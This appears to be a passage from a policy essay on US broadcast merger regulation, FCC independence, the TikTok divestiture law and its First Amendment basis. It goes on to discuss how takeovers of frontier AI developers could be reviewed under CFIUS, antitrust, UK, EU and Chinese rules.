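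Trusty disclosed the tickets, and they came too late to explain her vote. But Paramount was already pursuing Warner Bros. Discovery, and in April it asked the FCC to approve the Gulf states' investment in that purchase. A company that expects to return to the same regulator can benefit from goodwill without asking for a specific favor.

The FCC and the industry it regulates also draw on the same small group of specialists. Meredith Attwell Baker, a Republican commissioner, voted for Comcast's merger with NBCUniversal in January 2011 and announced in May that she was leaving to lobby for the combined company. Ajit Pai, who chaired the FCC in Trump's first term, now runs the wireless industry's trade association. Geoffrey Starks, a former Democratic commissioner, joined Latham & Watkins, a law firm that represented Skydance in its merger with Paramount.

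These moves create a motive to be lenient, but they do not prove that anyone was. Tom Wheeler led the cable and wireless industries' lobbying groups before he became chairman, then imposed internet rules that both industries fought. People who have worked in an industry may also understand it better than anyone else the agency could hire.

Lobbying gives companies a more routine advantage. In its review of Paramount's merger with Skydance, as in many other cases, the FCC let the parties argue their case to officials privately as long as they disclosed the contacts. Large companies can pay lawyers to do this for months. Most of those who objected to the merger had interests of their own, including a rival bidder, unhappy shareholders and a toy company angry about Paramount's trademark on the word "slime". The FCC found that none of the objectors had legal standing to file a formal petition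 to deny, treated their filings as informal objections and rejected them all.

The unions had a more serious complaint about job cuts, but their evidence came from press accounts of a presentation to Paramount's board. The FCC called this speculation. In the Tegna case, FCC staff had demanded the companies' own documents, found signs of planned cuts and ordered a hearing. Outsiders seldom have access to such documents, so the success of their complaints depends partly on how thoroughly the agency investigates.

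Industry capture alone does not explain the FCC's recent conduct. TV Technology's *Carr Defends Nexstar/Tegna Merger, Provides Details on Disney-Owned Station Enforcement Action* describes an FCC enforcement action against Disney over equal time for political candidates, and the agency also threatened ABC's affiliates. A regulator that simply served broadcasters would not have done either. Some companies got what they wanted while others faced investigations. Gomez calls the favorable treatment of Trump's supporters a "billionaire bypass". In her account, industry capture and political capture reinforce each other because companies gain influence over the regulator by pleasing the president.

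### Independent commissioners

For 90 years, the usual protection against presidential pressure was to give commissioners fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for cause. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement for the FTC in 1935, in Humphrey's Executor v. United States. Trump tested it in March 2025 by firing the FTC's two remaining Democrats, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

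On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove those who exercise it. The Court overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. It left open whether the Federal Reserve might be different.

FCC commissioners were vulnerable even before this ruling, because the Communications Act never expressly protected them from dismissal. Coats (2026, *SCOTUS*) reported that the decision allows a president to fire them without cause. Gomez, whose term expired at about the same time, said she would serve for as long as she was able (Coats, 2026, *Gomez Exits Her Term Defiant as FCC's Future Remains Unclear*). She was still on the commission in August, when she voted against repealing the national audience cap.

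Roberts argued that independence from the president does not produce neutral experts and often makes agencies more obedient to Congress. Voters can at least hold a president responsible. Humphrey's career supports Roberts's doubts about neutrality. But an election every four years is a weak check on how a president handles a single merger, particularly if the president benefits from the coverage that follows.

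Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress had given agencies broad powers, including the FCC's power to license broadcasters in the public interest, believing that presidents could not fully control those agencies. He asked whether Congress would have delegated so much if it had known they could. The same problem would arise for any new American agency that reviewed mergers, since Congress probably could not protect the agency's members from dismissal.

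Independence might not have changed the outcome in 2025. The Skydance-Paramount approval and Carr's remarks about Kimmel both came before the ruling, and presidents already chose the chairman, who controls the agenda. The one practical benefit of having commissioners from both parties was a public dissent from the Paramount approval, which went to a vote of the full commission because Gomez pressed for one and Carr agreed. FCC staff approved the Nexstar deal without a public dissent.

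### Fixed limits and published reasons

A numerical limit curbs bargaining only if officials cannot waive it. Nexstar needed a waiver, so the ownership limits made it more dependent on the FCC. Paramount's stations reached only 24% of households by the FCC's count, and nobody opposed renewing the one ownership waiver it needed, for a station in Minnesota. But Paramount still needed the FCC to find that the merger served the public interest.

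Removing the leverage in both cases would have required a ceiling that the FCC could not waive and automatic approval for ordinary deals below it. Automatic approval would also let through an unsuitable buyer who stayed under the ceiling. A separate list of disqualifications, such as fraud or foreign state control, could block some of those buyers without a general inquiry into the public interest.

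In the Paramount case, the FCC's published reasons did not prevent the bargain, but they let readers compare its answer to the unions with its answer to Skydance and see how closely the commitments matched the Center's requests. But officials can write a reasoned order without revealing why they acted. A rule requiring the FCC to publish every offer and invite comment before voting would have exposed Skydance's letter to criticism when that criticism could still have affected the decision.

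### Deadlines and court review

A binding deadline would have weakened the FCC's position with Paramount. A limit of 180 days from the second notice would have expired in mid-May 2025, about seven weeks before the settlement. The deal would have to be approved automatically at the deadline unless the FCC gave reasons that a court could review promptly. Otherwise the agency could meet the deadline by ordering a hearing, which would end most deals.

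Closing a deal quickly can also help a company avoid scrutiny. In *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-Tegna Merger* (FCC, 2026), Gomez said that Nexstar received its government clearances and closed the purchase on the same day, which she called an effort to escape judicial review. A short waiting period between approval and closing would give opponents time to go to court.

They would also need a court that could hear their case. On March 20, the day after FCC staff approved the Nexstar deal, opponents asked the full commission to review it, and they could not appeal until the commission ruled. The FCC said it expected to act by the end of the year, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). Congress could limit this delay by treating a staff decision as final, and therefore open to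 appeal, if the commissioners did not review it within a month or two.

Court review was more effective when a company decided to fight. In November 2026 a federal court granted Disney and ABC a preliminary injunction that halted the FCC's early review of the licenses of stations ABC owns, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Court Ruling Halts FCC Early License Review of ABC Stations* (2026). Disney was defending licenses it already held, so it could challenge an official action without risking the collapse of a deal while it waited. Paramount needed the FCC's consent to complete a sale, and even a strong case against the FCC would have been of little use if the buyer had left before the court ruled.

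## Can ownership be restricted where there is no broadcast license?

The FCC could bargain with Paramount and stall Sinclair because broadcasters cannot operate without FCC licenses. AI developers need no such license, so a limit on who may own them would have to survive a First Amendment challenge without the argument courts have accepted for broadcast ownership rules. The nearest precedent is the 2024 law that forced the sale of TikTok's American business. The Supreme Court upheld that law on narrow grounds.

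### Scarcity and the license

The First Amendment normally keeps the government from choosing who may publish. Broadcasting is an exception, and the reasoning behind it has four steps:

- Stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so more people want to broadcast than can.
- The government therefore has to choose among them, and does so by granting licenses.
- Nobody has a constitutional right to a license, so the government can refuse one in the public interest without violating the applicant's freedom of speech.
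- A limit on who may hold licenses is lawful if it is a reasonable way to serve the public.

Lawyers call this the scarcity doctrine. The Supreme Court's best-known statement of it is *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had aired a preacher's attack on the writer Fred Cook, and the FCC told it to give Cook free time to reply. The Court upheld the order, reasoning that when only a few people can broadcast, the public's interest in hearing different views outweighs a station's wish to control its own programs. Five years later the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

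In 1978, *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* extended the reasoning of *Red Lion* from programs to owners, upholding the ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same city. Publishers objected that they had to give up one kind of speech to engage in another. The Court answered that they could still seek a station in a different city, and that the rule did not depend on what anyone printed or aired. It accepted the FCC's prediction that separate owners would produce more varied news, though the agency had little proof.

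The doctrine has had critics from the start. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1959 that land and paper are scarce too, and that people allocate them by buying and selling. Justice Clarence Thomas has said he is open to reconsidering *Red Lion*, but the Court has never overruled it.

The spectrum scarcity doctrine would not help a government that wanted to limit who owns AI developers. Advanced chips and electricity are in short supply, but one company's model does not interfere with another's, and developers do not need the government to assign them a frequency. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to cable television, where the barriers to competition were economic rather than physical.

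### The cable limit

In 1992 Congress told the FCC to limit how many subscribers one cable company could serve. It worried that a very large company could make a new channel fail by refusing to carry it. The FCC set the limit at 30% of subscribers nationwide. It estimated that a new channel needed access to 40% of the market, which would still be available if the two largest companies each served 30% and both refused the channel.

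The D.C. Circuit had upheld the statute, but in 2001 it struck down the FCC's 30% limit on one cable company's share of the market. Because scarcity did not apply to cable, the FCC had to show that the danger was real rather than conjectural. The limit would leave 40% of the market open to a channel even if the two largest companies both refused to carry it, but the FCC had no evidence that they would act together. If only one company refused, a 60% limit would leave the same 40% open, so the FCC had not justified the 30% limit.

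The FCC adopted the 30% limit again in 2007, and the same court threw it out again in 2009. This time the court relied on ordinary administrative law, which requires agencies to consider the relevant evidence. The FCC had not properly considered competition from satellite and telephone companies. Satellite companies alone served about a third of subscribers, and a viewer who wanted a channel their cable company didn't carry could switch to one of them.

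The newspaper rule survived in court in 1978 on the basis of a prediction, but the cable limit failed there twice because the FCC could not connect its number to a particular harm in the current market. A cap on one AI developer's share of users would probably need evidence of the same kind of connection, and that evidence would go out of date much faster than it did in cable.

### The TikTok law

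Officials tried two other approaches to TikTok before Congress acted, as the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts. In 2020 President Trump used emergency economic powers to prohibit dealings with ByteDance, TikTok's parent, which has operations in China. Courts blocked the prohibitions because they exceeded those powers. In 2021 and 2022 ByteDance negotiated a mitigation agreement with the government, but officials decided it would not reduce the risk enough.

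In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which is part of U.S. Congress' *118th Congress Public Law 50*. It works as an ownership rule for software, and it differs from the foreign ownership cap in Section 310 of the Communications Act in several ways:

| | Section 310(b) | TikTok law |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners covered | All | Those based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
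| Threshold | More than 20% of a license holder or 25% of its parent | 20% or more |
| What counts | Equity and votes, measured separately | A "stake", which the law does not define |
| Who decides on exceptions or sales | The FCC | The president |
| Consequence | No license | Penalties for app stores and hosting companies |

A company also counts as controlled by an adversary if it is "subject to the direction or control" of someone based in one of the four countries, however small that person's stake.

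To keep TikTok available, ByteDance had to complete a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine that a foreign adversary will no longer control the app and that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates under adversary control. That includes cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The second condition is much stricter than ordinary merger law, which lets a buyer keep using the seller's technology.

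Congress had no license to revoke, so it aimed the penalties at the companies that TikTok depends on. Users face no penalty, but an app store or hosting company that keeps distributing a banned app can owe up to $5,000 for each American user who gets access as a result. With TikTok's 170 million American users, the maximum would be $850 billion.

The law names ByteDance and TikTok, and it lets the president designate other apps after a public notice and a report to Congress. Those other apps must have more than a million monthly users and let people see content that other users have made. A chatbot that answers each person privately does not meet the second condition, though one with a public feed of users' creations might. ByteDance's chatbots are covered anyway, because the law applies to every app the company operates. A chatbot from another Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, could fall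 outside the law.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

American courts mainly use two tests for laws that burden speech. If a law targets particular messages, they apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. If a law is neutral about content, they apply intermediate scrutiny. The law must then serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden speech much more than necessary.

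The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the TikTok law, citing data collection and covert manipulation of what users see. The Supreme Court affirmed on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing the case and two days before the ban was to begin. No justice dissented, but the Court's reasoning differed from the D.C. Circuit's.

The Court was not sure that the First Amendment applied. TikTok had found no case in which the Court had treated "a regulation of corporate control as a direct regulation of expressive activity". But ByteDance could not realistically sell TikTok in the time allowed, so the law amounted to a ban, which would clearly burden TikTok's users. The Court therefore assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied.

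The justices then chose intermediate scrutiny. TikTok could not escape the law by changing the videos it showed, which suggested that the law was not about content. The government's concern about data was also unrelated to what anyone said. TikTok collects information such as users' locations, contacts and private messages, and Chinese law can require companies to hand over data. The government feared that China could use this information to track federal employees or blackmail people.

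TikTok replied that China was unlikely to do this because it had easier ways to get the same information. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction, even though the public record did not establish that China had taken American users' data through ByteDance. It also refused to require a milder remedy, such as limits on data sharing. Jenna Leventoff of the American Civil Liberties Union had argued, on a panel published by Hendrix and Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, that a ban would not stop China from buying data from brokers or hacking other companies. Congress addressed part of that objection in the same package of laws by prohibiting data brokers from selling sensitive data to adversary countries.

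The government's other reason, that China might secretly alter what Americans see, was harder to call neutral. The Court avoided that question by concluding that Congress would have passed the law for the data concerns alone, since the House report dealt mostly with data. That conclusion is debatable. *The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, described the bill's purpose as stopping adversaries from "targeting, surveilling, and manipulating the American people". Anupam Chander, the law professor who moderated the panel, noted that the bill's sponsor had told reporters he was especially worried about propaganda.

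Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, was glad the Court had not endorsed the manipulation argument. He wrote, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He also doubted that the law was neutral about content, but thought the danger to Americans' data was serious enough to justify it anyway. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the First Amendment plainly applied.

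The Court stressed "the inherent narrowness" of its holding. It relied on the combination of TikTok's size, the data TikTok collected and a foreign adversary's power over its parent company, and said that a law aimed at "any other speaker" would need a separate inquiry. Techdirt's *In Upholding The TikTok Ban, SCOTUS Compromises*, by a critic who had filed a brief in the case, predicts that these limits will not restrain governments. It argues that a government that wants to suppress speech can follow the ruling's example by citing national security and leaving the courts too little time for a proper review. Wang and Lee argue more moderately in *The Exception That Persists* that courts developed their deference to the government in disputes over physical equipment, such as the Chinese company Huawei's, and that nobody can neatly separate sensitive data from protected speech on a platform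 like TikTok. The same is true of a chatbot, because its records consist of what people have said to it.

### A year without enforcement

The day after the ban began, Trump returned to office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. The law allows one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certifies that binding agreements for a sale are in place. No such agreements existed in January 2025, but Trump postponed enforcement repeatedly for a year.

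Attorney General Pam Bondi assured Apple, Google, Oracle and others by letter that they could keep doing business with TikTok. Her letters relied on the president's constitutional responsibility for national security and foreign affairs. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had been one of the TikTok law's leading defenders, called this a radical theory in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025). He wrote that it would let presidents nullify Congress's powers over foreign affairs "whenever the president finds them inconvenient".

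Only the attorney general can seek penalties, so the threat of an $850 billion penalty depended on the president's willingness to use it. On the 2024 panel, Leventoff had worried that a president would use the law to ban companies whose executives had annoyed him. Instead, a president kept a banned app online and then judged who could buy it. Both are possible when one elected official can enforce an ownership rule and decide whether a sale complies with it.

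In September 2025 Trump issued an order approving a sale plan and delaying enforcement for another 120 days, according to Law360's *TikTok Divestiture Deal Revolves Around IP Considerations* (2025). The deal closed on January 22, 2026 (Berg, 2026, *TikTok Seals Joint Venture Deal For US Operations*).

### Did the sale change control?

A new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, now runs the American app. ByteDance owns 19.9% of it and American and other investors own 80.1%, as WHMI reported. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi-backed investor MGX each hold 15%, according to *TikTok US Joint Venture Finalized With Majority American Ownership*. ByteDance's share is just below the 20% at which the law would automatically treat the venture as controlled by an adversary, much as News Corporation kept its votes in Fox just under the FCC's benchmark.

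ByteDance has lost legal control, at least on paper. Under the 2025 plan it would appoint one of seven directors, Built In reported. Actual control depends more on the recommendation algorithm, which decides what each user sees, and accounts of who controls that differ in emphasis:

- A memo by the House Republican Policy Committee on the September 2025 order puts the algorithm, the code and content moderation under the venture's control.
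- Reuters reported from unnamed sources that ByteDance would give up control of the algorithm, data and content but keep ownership of TikTok's American business operations.
- Arun (2026), in *The Right to Access Foreign Communicative Infrastructure*, describes an arrangement in which ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the new owners.
- The Justice Department (2026) concluded in July that the venture operates independently of ByteDance and has revised the algorithm.

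All four accounts could be accurate. The venture may run a licensed copy of ByteDance's algorithm that it has retrained on American data, which Built In said was the plan. In that case the venture would decide what Americans see from day to day but might still depend on ByteDance for the underlying technology. If ByteDance also kept the advertising and shopping businesses, the FCC's old test for actual control would give a mixed result, because it covers who receives the profits as well as who sets policy.

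The evidence that control has moved is therefore stronger than the evidence that the sale met the law's second test. A continuing license looks like the kind of "operational relationship" that Congress prohibited. Investors in TikTok's competitors sued over this in March 2026. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they allege that ByteDance can still push propaganda to American users and take their data, and that Trump steered the business to "a consortium of his allies and benefactors". The investors have money at stake, but a court could check their claims against the contracts.

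The Justice Department's opinion is not an independent check, because the department wrote it for the White House, which had already approved the deal and wanted to know whether federal employees could use TikTok at work. A separate law bans the app from government devices if it comes from ByteDance or a company ByteDance owns, and the department read "owned" to require a controlling stake. Techdirt mocks this reading in its *tiktok ban* archive and points out that Americans still use the same app officials had called a security threat. In August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) told agencies they could allow the app.

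Rozenshtein, whom Arun quotes, has "serious concerns" about whether the deal addresses the security risks, partly because outsiders cannot see how the algorithm license works. Some members of Congress share these concerns. TikTok is due to answer a House committee's questions about Chinese influence on December 15, after pulling out of an earlier session, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), which summarizes a report by the American news site The Information.

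The sale also shows that a rule about foreign adversaries can leave concentrated media ownership unaddressed. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is the father of David Ellison, whose company controls CBS and CNN. An FCC cross-ownership limit might once have prompted questions about such a combination, but the TikTok law excludes only buyers controlled by one of four countries.

### Is an AI model's output protected speech?

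The Supreme Court has not decided whether an AI system's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media company's choice and arrangement of posts as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a concurrence that the result might differ if the company left those choices to an AI system. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech.

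The legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment covers most AI output, because people have a right to receive information and to use tools to create their own speech. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees, arguing that developers cannot predict most of what their models will write, so no person is communicating when a model answers.

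Salib's argument is strongest when nobody at the company anticipated the model's answer, and weaker when the company has written instructions on how to treat political subjects, as xAI did for Grok. The argument also does not settle whether users have a right to receive the answers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The ruling protected the American readers' rights, whatever rights the foreign publishers had. A court could likewise protect people who want a model's answers without deciding that the model or its developer is speaking.

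### Is a limit on owners a limit on speech?

An ownership limit might be lawful even if a model's answers are speech, because it would not tell the developer what the model may say. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who campaigns against monopolies, defends this position in *On TikTok, the Supreme Court Did the Right Thing* (2025). She welcomes the TikTok ruling as good news for AI regulation and says the Court explicitly recognized that laws on corporate control do not directly regulate expression. That overstates the ruling, which left the question open. The Court said that TikTok had found no precedent for treating such laws as direct regulation of expression, and that it hesitated to create one.

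In *Foreign Control and the Corporate Form*, Park explains the missing precedent differently, arguing that courts had no such cases because Congress had never before used a forced sale to limit access to a platform for speech.

Arun goes further and argues that a forced change of owner itself burdens speech, because new owners bring new priorities and redesign what people see. She cites Elon Musk's changes to Twitter and extends the argument to foreign chatbots, which she thinks offer Americans ways of communicating that domestic companies do not. She also rejects the comparison with radio, because the limits on foreign broadcasters arose from scarce spectrum and fears of interference with military signals. In *Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, a speech in the House, Teachout and Pallone (2024) treat the same history as a reason to support the law.

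Arun's premise fits the evidence from Sinclair's stations and, less certainly, from Grok. Stronger proof that owners change a model's output would give the government a stronger reason to care who owns it, but would also help a challenger argue that an ownership rule is really about content.

The government could partly avoid the dilemma by regulating the number of independent owners without regard to anyone's opinions. In *Turner* the Court accepted that keeping many sources of information available is an important and neutral goal. A rule that singles out one owner is much more vulnerable. In 1987 Congress barred the FCC from extending temporary waivers of the newspaper rule, which affected only Rupert Murdoch. The D.C. Circuit struck the measure down the next year. The scarcity doctrine applied, since Murdoch was by then a domestic owner of licensed stations, but it was not enough to uphold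 a law that targeted him alone.

### Foreign adversaries and domestic owners

A limit on ownership by foreign adversaries has several legal advantages. The Supreme Court noted in the TikTok case that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Judges defer to Congress and the president on national security, and they accept predictions about it that the D.C. Circuit would not accept about cable. The Court described a law about a foreign adversary's control of a platform as "in many ways different in kind" from other rules that affect speech indirectly.

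The argument about data also applies to AI. People tell chatbots about their health, their legal problems and their employers' plans, which may be more revealing than a list of the videos they watch. But the argument works only if the data reaches the foreign company. When an American business downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the developer need not receive the conversations. The government would then have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden flaws in the model or slanted answers. Relying on slanted answers would again raise the manipulation question that the Court avoided.

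A limit on domestic owners would have none of these advantages. An American founder or investor has full First Amendment rights, and the government could not point to a foreign power that might demand the company's data. It would have to justify the limit on grounds of competition, plurality or safety, and produce the kind of evidence that the FCC lacked in the cable cases. Antitrust law is the safest basis. In a 1945 case against the Associated Press, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not exempt news organizations from antitrust law. A rule aimed at a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems, would also be easier to defend than one aimed at the model's politics, because the harm does not depend on persuading anyone.

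Investors from friendly countries fall between these two groups. Abu Dhabi's MGX could buy 15% of TikTok's American venture because the United Arab Emirates is not on the list of adversaries, and the TikTok law would not stop it from buying a much larger share of an AI developer. Congress could extend the list or write a separate limit for foreign states, but it would then have to explain why a government it treats as a partner is too dangerous to own part of an AI company.

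## Who can already review a takeover of a frontier AI developer?

No American law requires approval for a change of control specifically because the company develops AI. A buyer may still face several reviewers, acting under laws written with other industries in mind. Their powers depend on facts such as the buyer's nationality, the competition between the two companies or the seller's legal form. Some of the largest changes in the industry have avoided most of these reviews.

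### Foreign buyers and CFIUS

CFIUS can review any transaction that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Its regulations define control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it, and set no minimum ownership stake. In 2018 Congress also let it review some investments that fall short of control. These are investments in businesses involved with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). CFIUS can review even a small stake in such a business if the investor also gets a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in decisions about the technology or data.

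The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews deals only for national security risks. It can clear a deal, negotiate a mitigation agreement or send the case to the president, who can block the deal or order the investor to sell. Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS can open a case years after closing if it never cleared the deal. Filing is mandatory for certain investments in critical technology, and when an investor at least 49% owned by a foreign state buys at least 25% of a sensitive business.

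CFIUS has no power over a purely American buyer, even an unsuitable one. It is also more lenient than the FCC toward passive investment. If Paramount's Gulf investors bought the same kind of non-voting shares in an AI developer, with no board seat and no access to its technology, they might not need to notify anyone.

### State funds in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Foreign state funds have invested in all three companies. The table lists early investments whose approximate size is public. Later share sales have changed the percentages.

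| Developer | State investors | What is known about the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Joined a $6.6 billion round in 2024, in which all the investors together got about 4% |
| Anthropic | Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | A subsidiary paid almost $500 million in 2024 for about 3%, without votes |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority, GIC (Singapore) | Joined a $13 billion round in 2025, in which all the investors together got about 7% |
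| xAI | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority | Joined a $6 billion round in 2024 |

These stakes are far below the 25% that makes a filing compulsory for a state-owned investor. Less is known about the rights attached to them. Mubadala's shares had no votes because it bought them from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had held non-voting stock. A company that sells shares to the public must name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting stock, so a fund with a smaller stake can go unnamed.

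CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders usually learn of one only if the parties disclose it or the president blocks the deal. It may have examined and cleared some of these stakes. According to press reports from 2023, it has acted against Gulf investment in AI at least once, by making a fund owned by the Saudi state oil company sell its shares in Rain, an American start-up that designs AI chips.

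In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company. He still favored taking their money if they had no other role. A review of votes and board seats does not address this kind of influence, which also worried critics of the Paramount deal.

Some developers have themselves excluded foreign investors. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and other American AI companies kept Chinese investors out of their share sales, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms* (2026). A company can reverse such a policy if it needs the money.

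### Merger control

American antitrust law applies to buyers of any nationality. The parties must notify the government of most transactions above $133.9 million (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO*, 2026) and normally wait 30 days before closing. The antitrust agencies can ask for more documents, but to stop a deal they must persuade a court that it may substantially lessen competition.

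This test suits a merger between two AI developers but is much less useful when the buyer comes from another industry, because an oil company or newspaper owner that bought a developer would not remove a competitor. Investors can also invest heavily before they have to file anything. Non-voting shares need no filing, and notes that convert into voting shares need one only on conversion. Such notes can become very valuable, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes an $80 billion accounting loss at Anthropic to the rising value of notes it had issued. Companies can also license a developer's technology and hire its staff without buying the company.

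Britain's CMA has examined partnerships of this kind most closely. After a 15-month inquiry into Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, it concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA also decided that it could not investigate Amazon's investment in Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's British revenue was too low. An AI developer may have little revenue in a country when the important deals are made, and the investor may have had influence for several years by the time that revenue grows.

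### Companies that nobody can buy on the stock market

Some developers have made a hostile takeover almost impossible. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, of which the public can buy one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the seven founders would together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a separate trust would elect most of the directors.

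This protects Anthropic from an unwanted buyer, but control can still change without a purchase. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust for now, but the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If such a shift happened at a broadcaster, the FCC would probably treat it as a transfer of control that needed its consent. At Anthropic, antitrust officials would have no acquisition to examine, and CFIUS would have no role if the trustees were American.

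### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers domestic buyers as well as foreign ones. If a company does sensitive work in Britain in one of 17 fields, including AI, a buyer must get approval before its stake or voting rights in the company rise above 25%, 50% or 75%. The original regulations covered only AI used for identification or tracking, advanced robotics, or cybersecurity. A deal that closes without a required approval is void. The government can also review purchases that give a buyer only material influence, up to five years after they close.

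The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a research company with few customers can qualify. But ministers, like CFIUS, may consider only national security. A buyer might slant a chatbot's political answers without endangering national security, and the British rules on media plurality apply only to newspapers and broadcasters. The Act also came too late to cover Google's 2014 purchase of Britain's most important AI company, DeepMind, the London laboratory that now develops Gemini.

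In the European Union, each member state screens foreign investment, and some were slow to set up a system. Under revised rules that negotiators agreed in December 2025, every member state must screen investments in a common list of sensitive areas, including AI. The rules also cover investments by European companies that someone outside the EU controls, which closes the kind of gap that let Discovery own TVN in Poland. Member states make the final decision, and the European Commission can only give an opinion.

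The common rules cover investors from outside the EU. In 2025 ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment, bought about 11% of Mistral, the leading French AI developer. Both companies are European, so the revised rules would not prompt anyone to ask whether a supplier to the world's chipmakers should be a large shareholder in an AI developer.

### China reverses Meta's purchase of Manus

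China has gone furthest by undoing Meta's acquisition of Manus after the deal had closed. Manus makes AI agents that carry out tasks such as market research and coding. Chinese founders started the company in Wuhan and Beijing, and it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025. Meta bought it for about $2 billion that December and had integrated its operations by the time China intervened, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

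On April 27, 2026, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta (Michigan Public, 2026). Two of the founders had been unable to leave China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that by September Manus was operating independently again under its original team.

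The agency used rules from 2021 that require foreign investors to file before they take control of a business in an important sector, such as key technologies or internet services. Zhou notes that an investor with less than half of the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the business's decisions, staffing, finances or technology. A review has three stages and can take up to 105 business days, or longer in special cases. The government can then clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and can make the parties undo any steps already taken.

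Manus was no longer based in China, so China's legal basis depended on where the technology, staff and data had come from. Western rules mostly start from the company being bought. China's approach is harder to evade by reorganizing, but a founder who moves abroad cannot easily tell when the government's claim on the business ends.

The choice of law also meant that the agency did not have to explain its decision. Chinese officials had considered controls on exports of technology and data, but those could not reverse a change of owner. Under merger law, O'Melveny points out, the competition authority would have needed evidence of harm and would have had to publish its reasons. Outside lawyers and journalists have therefore had to infer China's motives, which they usually say include keeping advanced technology and talent away from an American rival. Their inference is plausible, but companies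 planning similar deals still have to guess which feature of the Manus deal was decisive.

The order shows that a government can reverse the takeover of an AI company several months after closing, at least if it has power over the founders. Separating a large developer would be harder than separating a small start-up if the buyer had already built the developer's models into its products. Even after a separation, Meta's engineers keep what they learned in those months.

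The United States also restricts some American investments in foreign technology companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would ban some of these investments and require investors to report others. The Treasury is taking comments until December 7.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Two state officials who enforce charity law set the most detailed conditions on control of an American AI developer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. It later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's oversight.

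Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's planned restructuring that October. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI held charitable assets in his state. Both could have sued to stop the plan. OpenAI also had a deadline, because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025.

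In the spring of 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general spent several more months on the details and announced in October that they would not object. The main terms come from the Delaware statement and from the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025):

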